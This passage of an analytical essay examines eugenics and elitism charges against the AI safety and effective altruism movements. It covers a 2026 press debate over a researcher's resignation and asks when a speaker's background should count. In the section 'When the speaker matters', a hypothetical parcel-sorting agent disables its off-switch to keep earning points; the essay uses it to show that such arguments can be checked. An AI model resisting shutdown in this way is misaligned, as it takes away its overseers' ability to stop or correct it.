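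The growth in papers doesn't settle the question. If the charges had prevented one safety paper in ten, about 1,420 would have appeared in 2025 without the charges, and the rise since 2020 would have looked much the same. Totals can also hide a loss among the people the charges concern most. Suppose 5% of potential recruits are Black and the charges put off half of them and nobody else. The field would be only 2.5% smaller but would have lost half of its Black recruits. It would also have lost some of the people best placed to point out its mistakes, and Cremer worried about losing that sort of feedback.

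To find out whether the charges put people off, organisers of introductory AI safety courses could easily ask those who drop out why they left. They should ask an open question first, because a list of reasons that includes "eugenics" would prompt people to choose it.

Surveys of the wider AI field suggest that the scandals did not reduce support for safety research. AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, asked people who had published at leading AI conferences whether society should give AI safety research more priority. In the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed and Bostrom's email became public, 69% said yes. In the autumn of 2023, after both events, about 70% did. But a person can want more safety research and still distrust the people who do it. No survey seems to have asked researchers or the public whether the charges of elitism or eugenics changed their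 trust in AI safety or effective altruism.

### The press debate of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that his post received 159 million views and says everybody was now discussing existential risk, formerly a "fringe obsession" of Bay Area rationalists. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks AI companies make poor messengers because people can reasonably suspect them of marketing or of wanting rules that suit them.

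Once the warning reached the public, critics began to ask who was behind it. Duncan's essay appeared eight days after the resignation. He argues that we need to understand the people making the warning in order to judge it, and that the loudest of them come from one twenty-five-year-old internet subculture. His summary accuses that subculture of incubating "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science, and an affection for autocracy". He also mentions "a program for breeding smarter children, promoted by an AI institute". If he means MIRI's interest in embryo selection, "program" is too strong, because MIRI was publicly unsure whether making people much cleverer would be good.

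Duncan's claim about influence is easier to defend. He describes friends, funders and partners who work throughout the laboratories, safety institutes and charities that define "AI safety". That is a good reason to want outsiders to check their work, regardless of their views on race.

Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University and has a fellowship at Harvard, made a more political case the next day. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) uses the TESCREAL acronym to introduce what she calls the cult of AI. She mainly fears that billionaires who believe in it will replace democracy with their own rule. In November she repeated the argument in *Engineering Dystopia*, an episode of a podcast about cults.

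Maréchal's essay fits Elon Musk, her main example, much better than it fits Coxon. She describes people who think they have a moral duty to build superintelligence as quickly as possible. Coxon resigned because he thought the companies were going too fast, and according to Duncan, Musk dismissed the affair as a psy-op. A policymaker who read the essay as a guide to AI safety would misunderstand what many safety researchers want.

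In *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, Wallens (2026) applied the acronym directly to warnings of an AI apocalypse, arguing that they hide reactionary aims, whether they come from former employees or chief executives. Torres had made a similar accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares a year earlier.

Other critics attacked the movement without mentioning eugenics. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined a laboratory, and that effective altruists used a "well-honed media manipulation playbook" to spread his message. Goertzel is an awkward ally for the other critics, because he represents Cosmism in the TESCREAL account and still wants to build AGI. A year earlier, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, had criticised longtermist ideas without attacking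 anyone's intellectual ancestry. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they say that they take long-term risks seriously but find "analytic weaknesses" in the extreme positions on both sides.

Politicians have made little visible use of the eugenics charge. Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism because they feared regulation and Chinese competition. Maréchal complains that most political and media elites avoid the TESCREAL argument, and that colleagues have told her the acronym is "a turn-off". Torres wants to change this, and in *Humor and Dread* (2026) announced talks with about 15 academics and activists about founding an anti-TESCREAL institute. Three weeks later, after the midterm elections, Torres hoped in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) that the still unnamed institute could influence young progressives entering Congress.

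### Replies, and the field's growing influence

Safety researchers usually answer the charge by separating the risk from the movement. *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that the TESCREAL label lumps together different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people working on it believe. Safety researchers also complain that critics call them cultists and alarmists instead of showing where the argument about dangerous AI goes wrong. This complaint has some merit, but it hardly answers people who object to specific remarks about race.

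Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed Coxon's post. According to Duncan, Hubinger wrote that his colleagues really do believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above one in ten within a decade. He was speaking about the risk, not the movement's history.

Some people who worry about AI have given up on effective altruism. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "It’s time for humanists to take the lead". Williams takes the danger as seriously as Coxon does. If more people followed Williams, effective altruists could lose credibility while concern about AI gained it.

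So far, the field's influence has grown. Gebru and Torres's paper and the row over Manifest both came in 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580. That number more than doubled in 2025. California and New York passed laws in 2025 requiring developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks. More than two dozen members of Congress responded to Coxon by saying something had to be done. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which made many employees with EA sympathies very rich, as the critic Shultz (2026) points out in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*.

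The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute is the one large loss that people connect with the eugenics charge, but the institute's quarrel with Oxford's philosophy faculty had begun years earlier. Still, the field's growth doesn't prove that the charges did no damage. AI systems improved greatly in these years, which would have drawn attention to their dangers anyway, and without the charges the field might have grown faster or recruited more widely. A rich foundation can also gain influence by paying researchers, even if the public doesn't trust them.

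### When the speaker matters

Duncan says we must understand the people giving the warning, while safety researchers say we should look at the warning itself. Who is right depends on whether the people giving it offer an argument that others can check or ask others to take something on trust.

Anyone can check the argument that an AI system might resist being switched off. Suppose an AI agent earns one point for each parcel it sorts. It sorts 100 an hour, and its operator wants to switch it off five hours early, so it would miss out on 500 points. If the agent always does whatever earns the most points, knows about the switch and can disable it without losing points, it will do so. A critic can reply that real systems don't choose their actions this way, or suggest giving the agent 500 points for allowing the shutdown. Researchers can test the first reply in experiments and work out whether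 the second creates new problems, such as an agent that tries to get itself switched off. Their findings would be the same if a eugenicist had thought of the argument, and rejecting it on that ground would be the genetic fallacy.

By contrast, outsiders can't directly check Coxon's statement about what his colleagues believe, so his honesty, knowledge and interests all matter. He worked at both companies, so he was in a position to know. He left two months before his shares vested, so he probably wasn't advertising for Anthropic, and even Goertzel thinks his fear is sincere. Hubinger's confirmation also helps, though confirmation from someone outside the company would help more.

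Goertzel's objection matters more if people treat the resignation as evidence that AI is dangerous. Suppose an open-minded researcher would resign in alarm 80% of the time if the danger inside a laboratory were serious, and 20% of the time if it weren't. An observer who started at even odds should then be 80% confident that the danger is serious. A researcher who was already convinced of the danger might resign 90% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second, so that resignation should raise the observer's confidence only to about 55%. The difference has nothing to do with the researcher's character, and it is no reason to doubt the shutdown argument, which never relied on anyone's resignation.

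The charge of race science is much less relevant to Coxon's statement. Someone who accepts a genetic explanation of racial gaps on poor evidence may judge other evidence badly too, which would be a fair reason to discount their guess about extinction, but this applies only to that individual. A 1996 email by Bostrom is almost no evidence of whether a 27-year-old engineer accurately described his colleagues in 2026. To discount Coxon's word because of his friends, a critic would have to show that people in those circles are unusually likely to misreport what others think.

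People's attitudes matter most when they ask for the authority to decide for everyone. AI companies' safety frameworks set out which dangers will make a company delay a model or add safeguards. Silva and Oduro observe that most frameworks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these dangers, but not racial discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception, because it sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's also covers discriminatory outcomes.

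Choosing these triggers means judging whose suffering is serious enough to stop a product. If the people choosing them thought some groups mattered less, that would be a good reason to give the choice to someone else, even if their technical work were flawless. The public can ask for a say without proof of such attitudes. A company could publish its reasons for each trigger and let outsiders, including people its products have harmed, challenge what it left out.

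Other researchers can examine the reasoning behind Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten, but most readers will have to decide how far to trust it. The closeness of the community is a problem for these readers, because ten researchers who learned about AI risk from the same forum and the same friends may have made the same mistake. An estimate from someone who studied the evidence without those ties would be more informative than another from the Berkeley community.
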